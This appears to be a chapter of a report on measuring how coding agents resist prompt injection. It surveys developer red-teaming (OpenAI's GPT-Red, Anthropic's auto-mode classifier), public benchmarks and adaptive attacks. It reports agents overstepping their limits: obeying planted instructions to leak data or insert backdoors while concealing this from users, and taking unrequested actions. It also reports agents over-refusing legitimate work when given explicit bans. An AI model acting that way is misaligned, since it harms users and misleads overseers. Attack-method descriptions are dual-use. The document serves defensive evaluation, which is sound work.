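OpenAI takes some steps to separate testing its fixes for known jailbreaks from searching for new ones. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. For Astra, it ran regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier periods and started new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Half the prompts in each fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data, so they better indicate how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

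### Anthropic's test of auto mode

In its March 2026 engineering account of auto mode, Anthropic reports testing its approval classifier on three sets of data.

| Data | Quick first stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

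The slower second stage cut false alarms from about one in twelve harmless calls to one in 250, which is rare enough that people will leave the tool switched on. But it also allowed some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, and these made up more than half of the final misses on the real cases.

A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%. At the lower rate, nine or more misses would have a 2.5% chance, and at the higher rate, nine or fewer would. With 1,000 cases and the same miss rate, the interval would run from about 15% to 20%. The count of nine is itself a little uncertain, because 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52 and Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

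The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for how Anthropic gathered and used the cases. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases and used them to compare designs, including versions that showed the classifier more of the conversation. The cases are therefore not a held-out set, and the miss rate on new cases could well be higher.

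In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. It tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 17% figure, which it called "the honest number", even though it makes the product look fallible. A study of human reviewers would be needed to find out how many of the same 52 actions a person would have approved.

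These tests also leave out most of what an attacker does. The synthetic set starts from the harmful action, such as a command that sends data to an untrusted server, and measures whether the classifier blocks it. It doesn't test whether text planted in a repository could get an agent to attempt the action. In this account, Anthropic gave no miss rate for the input probe, alone or combined with the classifier.

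### GPT-Red

OpenAI has published the most detail on how a developer can automate the attacker. It trained GPT-Red by self-play reinforcement learning, in which models improve by competing and receiving rewards. GPT-Red gets a scenario and a goal, sends an attack, observes the defending model's response, and tries again. It receives a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders are a varied group of language models that train at the same time and receive rewards for resisting attacks and finishing the original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working, and GPT-Red has to find different ones.

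OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, using a replica of a prompt-injection arena that Dziemian and colleagues described in 2025. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

That comparison measures the strength of the attackers, not the safety of a current model, since GPT-5.1 was already several releases old. OpenAI did not state in the article how many attempts or how much time each side had, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in effort. Even so, the result should worry anyone who relies on a list of attacks reported by hired testers. In at least 71% of the scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded and the human testers did not. Fixing everything the human testers found would have left most of the scenarios open to a stronger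 attacker, unless the fixes happened to protect those scenarios too.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a coding agent, Codex CLI running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, in ten held-out scenarios where the attacker's goal was to steal data. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only prompted to attack, and used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Ten scenarios are enough to show that the training helped, but too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

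In another experiment, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item and cancelling another customer's order. An attacker can therefore develop a working attack on a copy, where any limit on attempts against the live product doesn't apply.

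OpenAI trained GPT-Red and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, Sol had a sixth as many failures as the best production model from four months earlier.

These impressive gains are against direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The stranger who wrote in Mara's repository used an indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. For several indirect tests aimed at developer tools and browsing, OpenAI reports only that its latest model resists more than 97% of attacks, so the failure rate could be close to 3%, nearly sixty times the rate for direct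 injections.

Sol also had an advantage in the 0.05% test because it had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. OpenAI measured the rate in held-out environments, so Sol could not simply have memorised the scenarios, but it may have learned to resist the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to produce. A different attacker might therefore succeed more often.

An attack described as "mitigated" may still succeed some of the time. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new type of direct injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI has known about this attack class for several releases, and it now succeeds less than 10% of the time against Sol. If the rate is anywhere near 10%, an attacker with a few dozen independent attempts would probably still succeed.

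*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, describes a similar practice in which the company continuously runs a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models and uses the results to make them more resistant. Running the same attack methods on old and new versions helps distinguish an improved model from an easier test.

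### Injection results in system cards

Developers publish their most detailed injection figures in system cards. It is easy to mistake these figures for comparable ones when they measure different things. The agent may be writing code, calling tools or operating a graphical interface, the attacker may have one attempt or 200, and the developer's extra safeguards may be on or off.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attack success varied with the environment. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment without extra safeguards, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical screen. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, and OpenAI's system card for Astra gives that model's results on the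 same benchmark.

| Model | What the agent was doing | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical screen, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
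| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark: coding, tools and computer use together, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

Only the first row covers coding alone. If its 200 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 1.5%. In the graphical results, safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the successful attacks, so adding safeguards does not always make a weak result strong.

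The last two rows come from different attack sets, so they don't establish that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both comparisons, with an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 20.0% in the figures on Schneier's blog and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Because the same model's rate can differ by seven points between tests, comparisons within a set are more reliable than comparisons across sets. In OpenAI's set of 1,810 curated attacks, Astra did much better than Sol. In the set reported on Schneier's blog, Opus 5 did better than every other model tested, and the best model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%.

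Astra's 8.5% also combines three kinds of work. The rate for coding alone might be close to zero, with most of the successes in computer use, or higher than the average. Results for another model make the first possibility plausible. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on a Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use. Against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use environments, Haiku largely matched Anthropic's more capable models. Anthropic ran most of these tests without its production safeguards.

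Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests. It resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from the GPT-Red evaluations, up from 96.23%, which leaves about one failure in 480 queries. OpenAI averaged this rate over queries, whereas the 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. If the failures were independent, one in 480 would become about 3% over 15 attempts. The remaining difference could come from the attacks, the tasks or Astra's training against GPT-Red.

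The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios testing browser agents in Anthropic's own software. Counting each scenario once, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. The result does not apply to an agent that runs commands in someone's repository.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Anthropic tested the model in Claude Code and computer-use settings without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), instead describes the model as "more resistant". The system card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, and that in some circumstances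 it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

Testing without safeguards shows developers how much protection comes from the model itself. Users, however, run the model inside a harness with its own safeguards and settings. If Claude Code's classifier blocks actions that a prompt-injected model attempts, a figure from testing the model alone overstates the danger. A figure for auto mode therefore has to come from tests run in that mode.

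### Why developers should still test their own agents

Developers can run tests that nobody else can, such as switching off one safeguard at a time, attacking a model months before its release, and inspecting reasoning that the product hides from users. Anthropic could use 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, which an outside tester would have had to imitate. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red to the public because it is trained to attack, so the company's own staff are best placed to use it at full strength.

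Developers can also run searches on a very large scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip, to look for jailbreaks that work across many requests. The company said it would continue automated red-teaming after release, when a yearly outside audit would already be out of date.

The strongest argument for internal testing is that developers can fix the weaknesses they find, while outsiders can only report them and wait. When GPT-Red finds a weakness, OpenAI can train the next model against it. The success rate of one attack class fell from above 95% to below 10%, which shows that this training protects users. A developer that avoided hard tests to make its results look better would also leave criminals to find the weaknesses.

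The developer chooses the threat model, the judge, the stopping point and the results to publish, so tests by outside firms such as Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs can add evidence that a larger internal campaign cannot. Once a developer has trained a model on an attack, a good score on that attack no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar ones, and the developer has to find new attacks to test. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models pass nearly all the cases in them. It waited until Astra's training was complete before building another test, which measures how the model behaves after a safety check has refused an action, so that Astra could not have learned from it.

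## Public benchmarks that plant attacks in repositories and tools

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, attacks and scoring rules that anyone can download and run. A developer that tests its own agent chooses the attacks, the scoring and which results to publish, but with a public benchmark other people make those choices. Researchers who don't sell any of the products can run the same test on all of them, and readers who doubt a result can inspect the scoring code. Most of the attacks are static, meaning that their authors fixed them before trying them against the defence under test. The scores therefore show how an agent handles known attacks, but are much weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

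### A bug to fix and a planted instruction

*CodeIPI* asks an agent to fix a bug in a Python project. It is part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Ten of its 45 samples are ordinary bug fixes. The other 35 also contain a planted instruction to leak data, run a command or leave a lasting change in the project. The instruction is in the bug report, a source comment, the README or a configuration file. Ten of those 35 samples use source comments, and a harmful version of the comment in Mara's repository would fit among them.

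The scoring code mostly checks what the agent did by looking for leaked decoy secrets, planted commands and changed files. It then reports separate scores. Resistance is the share of the 35 attacks that the agent did not carry out, and task completion is the share of all 45 bugs that it fixed. Detection is the share of attacks that the agent explicitly pointed out, as judged by a language model.

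An agent that crashed on start-up would score 100% for resisting CodeIPI's 35 attacks, even though it fixed no bugs. CodeIPI therefore also has a combined score, which counts a run only if the agent fixed the bug and did not obey the attacker.

| Model | Attacks resisted | Bugs fixed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 73.3% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 91.1% | 88.9% |
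| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 100% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 100% | 91.1% |

GPT-4o mini looks as safe as GPT-4o in the first column, but it fixed only 20 of the 45 bugs. An agent that gets stuck early may never read the attacker's text, so some of its apparent resistance may just come from failing at the task. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed every bug and obeyed 11 of the 35 attackers.

These samples are too small for fine distinctions. GPT-4.1 resisted 34 attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted 31. If the two models were equally resistant, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 36% of the time. Inspect Evals describes attacks through code comments as "nearly neutralized" on the newer models, because GPT-4.1 resisted all ten and Sonnet 4.6 resisted nine. Even if all ten attacks fail, the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 26%.

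Only Sonnet 4.6 pointed out an attack, and it did so once. The other models either obeyed the attack or kept working on the bug without mentioning it. An agent that silently ignores a hostile comment protects its user for the moment, but the comment stays in the file for the next agent to read.

The agent's prompt in these runs also included an optional warning about injected instructions, so the table shows how each model does with that help. Five days after the date on these results, the maintainers fixed the leak detector, which had not been checking the results of tool calls for decoy secrets. Fifteen of the 35 attacks try to leak data, so the resistance rates may be somewhat too high. Outsiders know about this error because the change log is public, but they might not learn of a similar one in a company's private test.

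### Rule files, tools and running services

Programmers often download rule files, which tell an agent what style and tools to use, from people they don't know. In the AIShellJack test, described in *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 314 attacks in such files and asked two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, to tidy up the code in line with the rules. With Cursor set to select its model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project.

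These figures describe products from mid-2025 that the researchers had set to approve every command automatically. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even in part. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand, agreed with the automatic scoring 99.1% of the time, and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks did everything they were meant to do. Commands that only gather information about the machine succeeded 91% of the time, while attempts to send data out succeeded 56% of the time, so the headline rate would have been lower if more of the attacks had been attempts to send data out.

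The most useful comparisons are within the study. On one project, Claude 4 Sonnet obeyed 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, while Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed 76.8% and 41.1%. Each comparison used the same model and attacks, so the difference came from the harness or from chance, as each test ran only once. Wording mattered even more. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the text around 20 of the attacks in four ways, the number that succeeded ranged from none to 19. A developer that blocks 20 attacks in one wording may therefore learn little about whether it would block them in another.

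Also in 2025, researchers attacked six commercial coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot, through tool descriptions and tool results. They ran code of their choice on every combination of agent and model on which they tried this. Because they tailored their attacks to each agent, the result shows that such attacks were possible, but not how often an attack that wasn't tailored to the agent would succeed.

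*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested code interpreters, programs in which a model writes code and immediately runs it to answer a request. It combined two interpreters with six models. Attack success rates ranged from 48.4% to 62.5%, depending on the form in which the testers expressed the harmful request. Attacks through tool output or a fabricated conversation history succeeded more often than attacks in the user's own message. The overall rates are a poor guide to Mara's risk because attackers in this benchmark could also rewrite the agent's standing instructions or invent earlier conversations, and the stranger who left a comment in her repository could do neither.

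Hostile text can also come from software running while the agent works. If Mara's calendar fetches public holidays from another team's service, her agent will read the service's error messages to find out what went wrong. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker control of a service like this. In a simple research harness, 2,845 of 3,000 attacks (94.8%) succeeded. The rates were lower on commercial products, at 61.3% for OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code.

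The 3,000 trials cover only ten attacks and five models on one application, which the researchers rewrote in four programming languages, so many of the trials repeat nearly the same test. This makes the exact percentage less certain, but that hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether the attacks work.

Fu and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only where the agent encountered the hostile text, keeping the task and the text the same.

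| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| A diagnostic message in response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only the debugging file would have made it look nearly immune. The place where an agent encounters an attack can by itself change the success rate from 2% to 98%. This helps to explain why every attack failed in Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 4.6, while more than half of those on Claude Code in CARI succeeded. The two tests also used different models and settings.

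Adding general warnings to the agents' instructions did little to protect them. Adding explicit bans on particular operations stopped most attacks, but the agents then refused a good deal of legitimate work. A benchmark that measured only resistance to attacks would not have shown those refusals.

### A coverage test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode's approval system without an attacker. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 system administration requests, such as deleting old branches, cancelling stale jobs or restarting a service. The user's aim is clear, but which items the request covers is less clear, and the user's items sit beside similar ones that belong to other people. For each request, a fixed rule determines which items the agent may touch.

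The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 state-changing actions across the requests. The classifier never reviewed 93 of them (36.8%) because Anthropic exempts that kind of action, so a better classifier would have made no difference to them. To interpret a miss rate that Anthropic publishes for the classifier, readers therefore also need to know what share of harmful actions reaches it.

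Ji and colleagues therefore calculated the error rates twice.

| | All 253 actions | The 160 that the classifier reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions allowed | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
| Safe actions blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The 81% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%, calculated by grouping actions from the same request because they are not independent. Another language model, Claude Opus, labelled each action as safe or unsafe. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Labelling errors at that rate could shift the miss rate by about ten percentage points, but could not bring it near the 17% that Anthropic reported.

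Even so, the two figures are compatible. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 cases of overreach in its employees' ordinary work. AmPermBench consists entirely of deliberately ambiguous requests, and its paper warns against comparing the two rates directly. How often a user should expect a miss depends on how often their requests are ambiguous in this way, which neither test measures.

The study does support a comparison between auto mode and no approval system at all, and on its 128 requests auto mode added little. With the same model, the agent safely completed 29.7% of the tasks in bypass mode, which has no approval system, and 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of four tasks. The tests date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the starting mode on every plan only with a later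 release, version 2.1.283.

A single sentence in the prompt can also change the result. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks that counts how often agents do things nobody asked for. Claude Code did so in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do, and in 17.1% without that statement. Most people don't write such a statement when they ask for a bug fix, so the second figure is probably closer to everyday use.

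### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what the attackers want, what counts as success, and conditions such as how many attempts they get. Two rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately.

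They give an example from research on jailbreaks. The inventors of one method reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But they had drawn 392 responses per harmful request for their own method and one for the rival. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

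So the new method could have scored higher only because it had more tries. To measure the effect of repeated tries, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 harmful requests with no jailbreak. With 50 tries per request and a high randomness setting, they got a harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model.

A judge's errors can also make two equally vulnerable agents look different. Suppose that attacks on each agent succeed 50% of the time, and that the judge classifies 80% of each agent's runs correctly. On agent A it misses 24% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. On agent B it misses 10% and wrongly counts 30%. The reported success rates are then 46% for A and 60% for B. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both agents.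 Testers have to measure both kinds of error separately for each agent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that published comparisons rarely meet the conditions. The attack benchmarks above don't meet them either.

| Source | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A rule file | The agent runs a matching command, even in part | 41% to 84% |
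| Inspect Evals | Text in a project | The agent leaks a decoy, runs a command or leaves a lasting change | 3% to 31% |
| Ba and colleagues | Messages, tool output, history or standing instructions | The harmful effect appears in the test environment | 48% to 63% |
| Fu and colleagues, on Codex and Claude Code | A running service | The agent completes the attacker's action | 59% to 61% |

The rates in the last column can be compared only between agents tested on the same benchmark under the same settings. They don't show that code interpreters are safer than coding editors, or that agents have improved since 2025. These limits don't matter when the aim is only to find out whether an attack is possible, because one confirmed success is enough. A developer that claims to have mitigated nearly every attack has to explain successes like those in CARI, whatever the exact rate.

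### Retired models and unpublished attacks

Researchers often can't repeat an old test on a new model to find out whether agents have improved. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) audited six papers on attacks against agents that operate a browser or a desktop. For four of them, the company had withdrawn the attacked model and the researchers had not released the exact text of their attacks, so nobody can now reproduce those results or run the same attacks on a newer model.

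In WASP, one of the six benchmarks, the attack success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Agents took an intermediate step towards the attacker's goal in 58.3% of cases, which is the benchmark's headline rate. Attackers reached the goal itself in 0% to 17% of cases, depending on the model.

Saban rewrote the published techniques by hand and tried them, along with other attacks, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a simulated browser. Two of 158 attacks were counted as successes, but both were on a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. Saban excluded that task, leaving no successes in 140 attacks. The exclusion is reasonable, and the paper reports both figures so readers can judge it. The rewritten attacks only approximate the missing originals, which came from automated searches for effective wording. The originals might still succeed.

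The same two models did far worse in a coding test where the attacker had written a skill file, a document that gives an agent instructions for a particular job. Against Sonnet 4.6, the average success rate over three methods was 33.3%, but one method succeeded in all 40 attempts and the other two never succeeded in 80 attempts. Against GPT-5.4, the average over six methods was 66.8%, and the best method succeeded 79% of the time.

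Saban concludes that developers have trained their models to resist attacks in browsers, where researchers have tested them heavily, and that this training does not carry over to coding. The wide gap between the browser and coding results deserves attention, especially since Anthropic had reported that attack success in its own browser test fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. However, the browser and coding tests used different attacks and different scoring, which may explain some of the gap. A program checked the browser runs for specific traces, while a language model judged the coding runs.

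### How benchmarks age

Public benchmarks become less informative as developers train models on them. They may do so unintentionally, because the tasks and attacks are on the internet, where developers collect training data. A model may also train on attacks that resemble the ones in the benchmark. Saban thinks the most likely reason the handwritten browser attacks failed is that models had already learned from such training to reject that sort of phrasing.

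Claude Sonnet 4 resisted four in ten of the attacks that CodeIPI places in code comments, and Sonnet 4.6 resisted nine in ten. The score alone does not show whether the newer model is better at judging whose instructions to follow or has learned to distrust comments that look like the ones in the test. Testers could find out by writing new attacks to the same design and comparing the scores. If the model does much worse on the new attacks, the old score overstated its resistance.

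Keeping the attacks secret slows this down, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scoring or seeing what the test covers, which are the main reasons for having a public benchmark. A sensible compromise is to publish the design, the scoring code and some sample attacks, and hold back the rest.

The other problem is that models come to recognise tests, as Anthropic's latest ones increasingly do. Benchmarks contain many clues, such as tiny projects, no network connection and conveniently placed secrets. One of CodeIPI's decoys is a file with "canary" in its name, a term security engineers use for planted bait. Both problems usually make an old benchmark overstate how safe a new agent is.

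In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated test environments automatically to try to overcome the limits of fixed tests. A planning model turns a starting idea into a scenario, using a collection of more than 500,000 tools and skills. Each scenario has a harmless task, a working environment and a hidden rule that defines unsafe behaviour. Before accepting a scenario, the system checks that its scoring program passes a known safe outcome and flags a known unsafe one. The system produced over 10,000 scenarios in 50 fields of work, and a typical scenario takes 97 tool calls to complete. Human reviewers checked a sample of the scoring programs and found 99.3% correct.

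An attacking program then alters the environment over several rounds, for example by changing files, tools or the agent's memory. It uses the agent's score to choose its next changes, while the task and the definition of harm stay the same. Across 15 agents, each with five models, 85.0% of the attacks succeeded. Changing the whole environment worked only about 2% better than changing the instructions alone in simple scenarios, but about 17% better in the most complex ones. Short benchmarks may therefore miss weaknesses that appear only in long tasks.

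Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of agent explained a further 7.6% of the variation in success rates after they accounted for the model and how well it did the ordinary task. That fits the gap between Cursor and Copilot in AIShellJack.

The 85% figure reflects the attacking program's search for its best result over several rounds, so it is not the chance that a single attack succeeds. The scenarios also cover many kinds of work besides programming, so they do not represent what programmers ask of Claude Code or Codex. Generating fresh scenarios makes it harder for a model to memorise the test, but they all come from one process and share its patterns. If a developer trains a model on enough of them, new ones may no longer be unfamiliar to it.

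## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Suppose a developer trains its agent to ignore comments like the one in Mara's repository, then tests it on 1,000 of them, and every one fails. The stranger who wrote the original can install the same agent at home and reword the comment until the agent changes the README. The developer can infer very little about that final wording from the 1,000 failures, because the stranger chose it for getting past the training.

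The developer's 1,000 comments are static attacks, while the stranger's comment is an adaptive attack, which the stranger revises based on how the defence responds. The stranger also has the advantage of going last, because the developer has to release the agent before the stranger starts and can't respond until somebody notices the attack.

### From image classifiers to agents

Researchers learned this with programs that label images. An attacker can change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the program mislabels it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated defences published at leading conferences. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images.

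A year later, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why some defences had looked strong. The usual attack calculates how each small change to an image would affect the classifier's output, then makes the most damaging changes. Some defences only disrupted that calculation. The classifier still made the same mistakes, and attackers who found them another way succeeded. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues were still publishing attacks designed for particular defences.

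One approach, generating new attacks against the classifier throughout its training, did give meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's self-play between GPT-Red and its defenders follows the same principle, so there is reason to expect it to protect better than training on a fixed list of attacks.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which shows how much a static test can understate an agent's vulnerability. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel, chat and banking work. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write attacks for this model, and tested them on office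 tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments without adjustment.

CAISI then repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. As in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, the rise was smaller than independent attempts would have produced, because the agent resisted some goals much better than others. Downloading and running an untrusted program, the goal most relevant to a coding agent, had a high success rate.

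### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out to show that researchers were testing defences badly. They chose twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. These added instructions to the prompt, trained the model on known attacks, filtered its inputs or outputs, or ran a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about.

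All their attacks follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the promising attempts and revises them. They ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods calculate which changes to the text should help, using the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model had five tries per session, saw the response and score after each, and learned from 32 sessions per case.
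- In evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the better earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The table gives the results of evolutionary search on AgentDojo for the defences that could be added to any model.

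| Defence added | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
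| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when no defence was in place. The search succeeded in about half to four-fifths of the scenarios, so a developer who ran only the static attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no further protection.

PIGuard did best with Gemini, but it cut Gemini's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. Differences of a few points between the rows mean little because results varied a lot between runs of the search.

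The tests favoured the attacker in one respect, by giving the search the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider usually can't see. They also involved office work on 2025 models, so the percentages don't carry over to Claude Code or Codex. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because in most of their scenarios an attack on such a system could not succeed. Their evidence that the result depends on the attacker is much harder to dismiss, since the same defence, model and benchmark gave 0% or 89% depending on who was attacking.

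### A competition that rewarded hidden attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later public competition to attack newer models, with a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan ran it for three weeks, and its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times.

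Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. The organisers copied real open-source projects, imitated code reviews on GitHub and started each scenario partway through a conversation based on real transcripts. Participants could write in a place an attacker might plausibly control, such as a comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. In one kind of scenario, the user asked for a bug fix and the attacker wanted the agent to insert a backdoor.

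In nearly all the scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden, so it counted only if the agent's final message gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. If Mara's agent had obeyed the comment and then told her so, the stranger's attack would not have counted. Programs checked the agent's actions in most scenarios, and a language model judged the final message.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, followed by Kimi K2 at 4.8%. The three Claude models had rates of 1.3% (Haiku 4.5), 1.0% (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.5% (Opus 4.5). The secrecy rule lowered all these rates. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of harmful actions also passed the test of the final message, which implies that the model took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

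Although only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rate per attempt is low partly because it includes beginners' attempts. It also depends on a small group, as the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. For coding, Dziemian and colleagues report a rate of 2.51%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.41% to 2.62%. That interval is about as narrow as it would be if every attempt were independent, so it understates the uncertainty about how often a different group of attackers would succeed.

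Coding was the safest of the three settings. Attack success rates were 3.13% for agents operating a graphical screen and 4.82% for other agents that used tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect this is because the realistic coding transcripts resembled material from the models' safety training.

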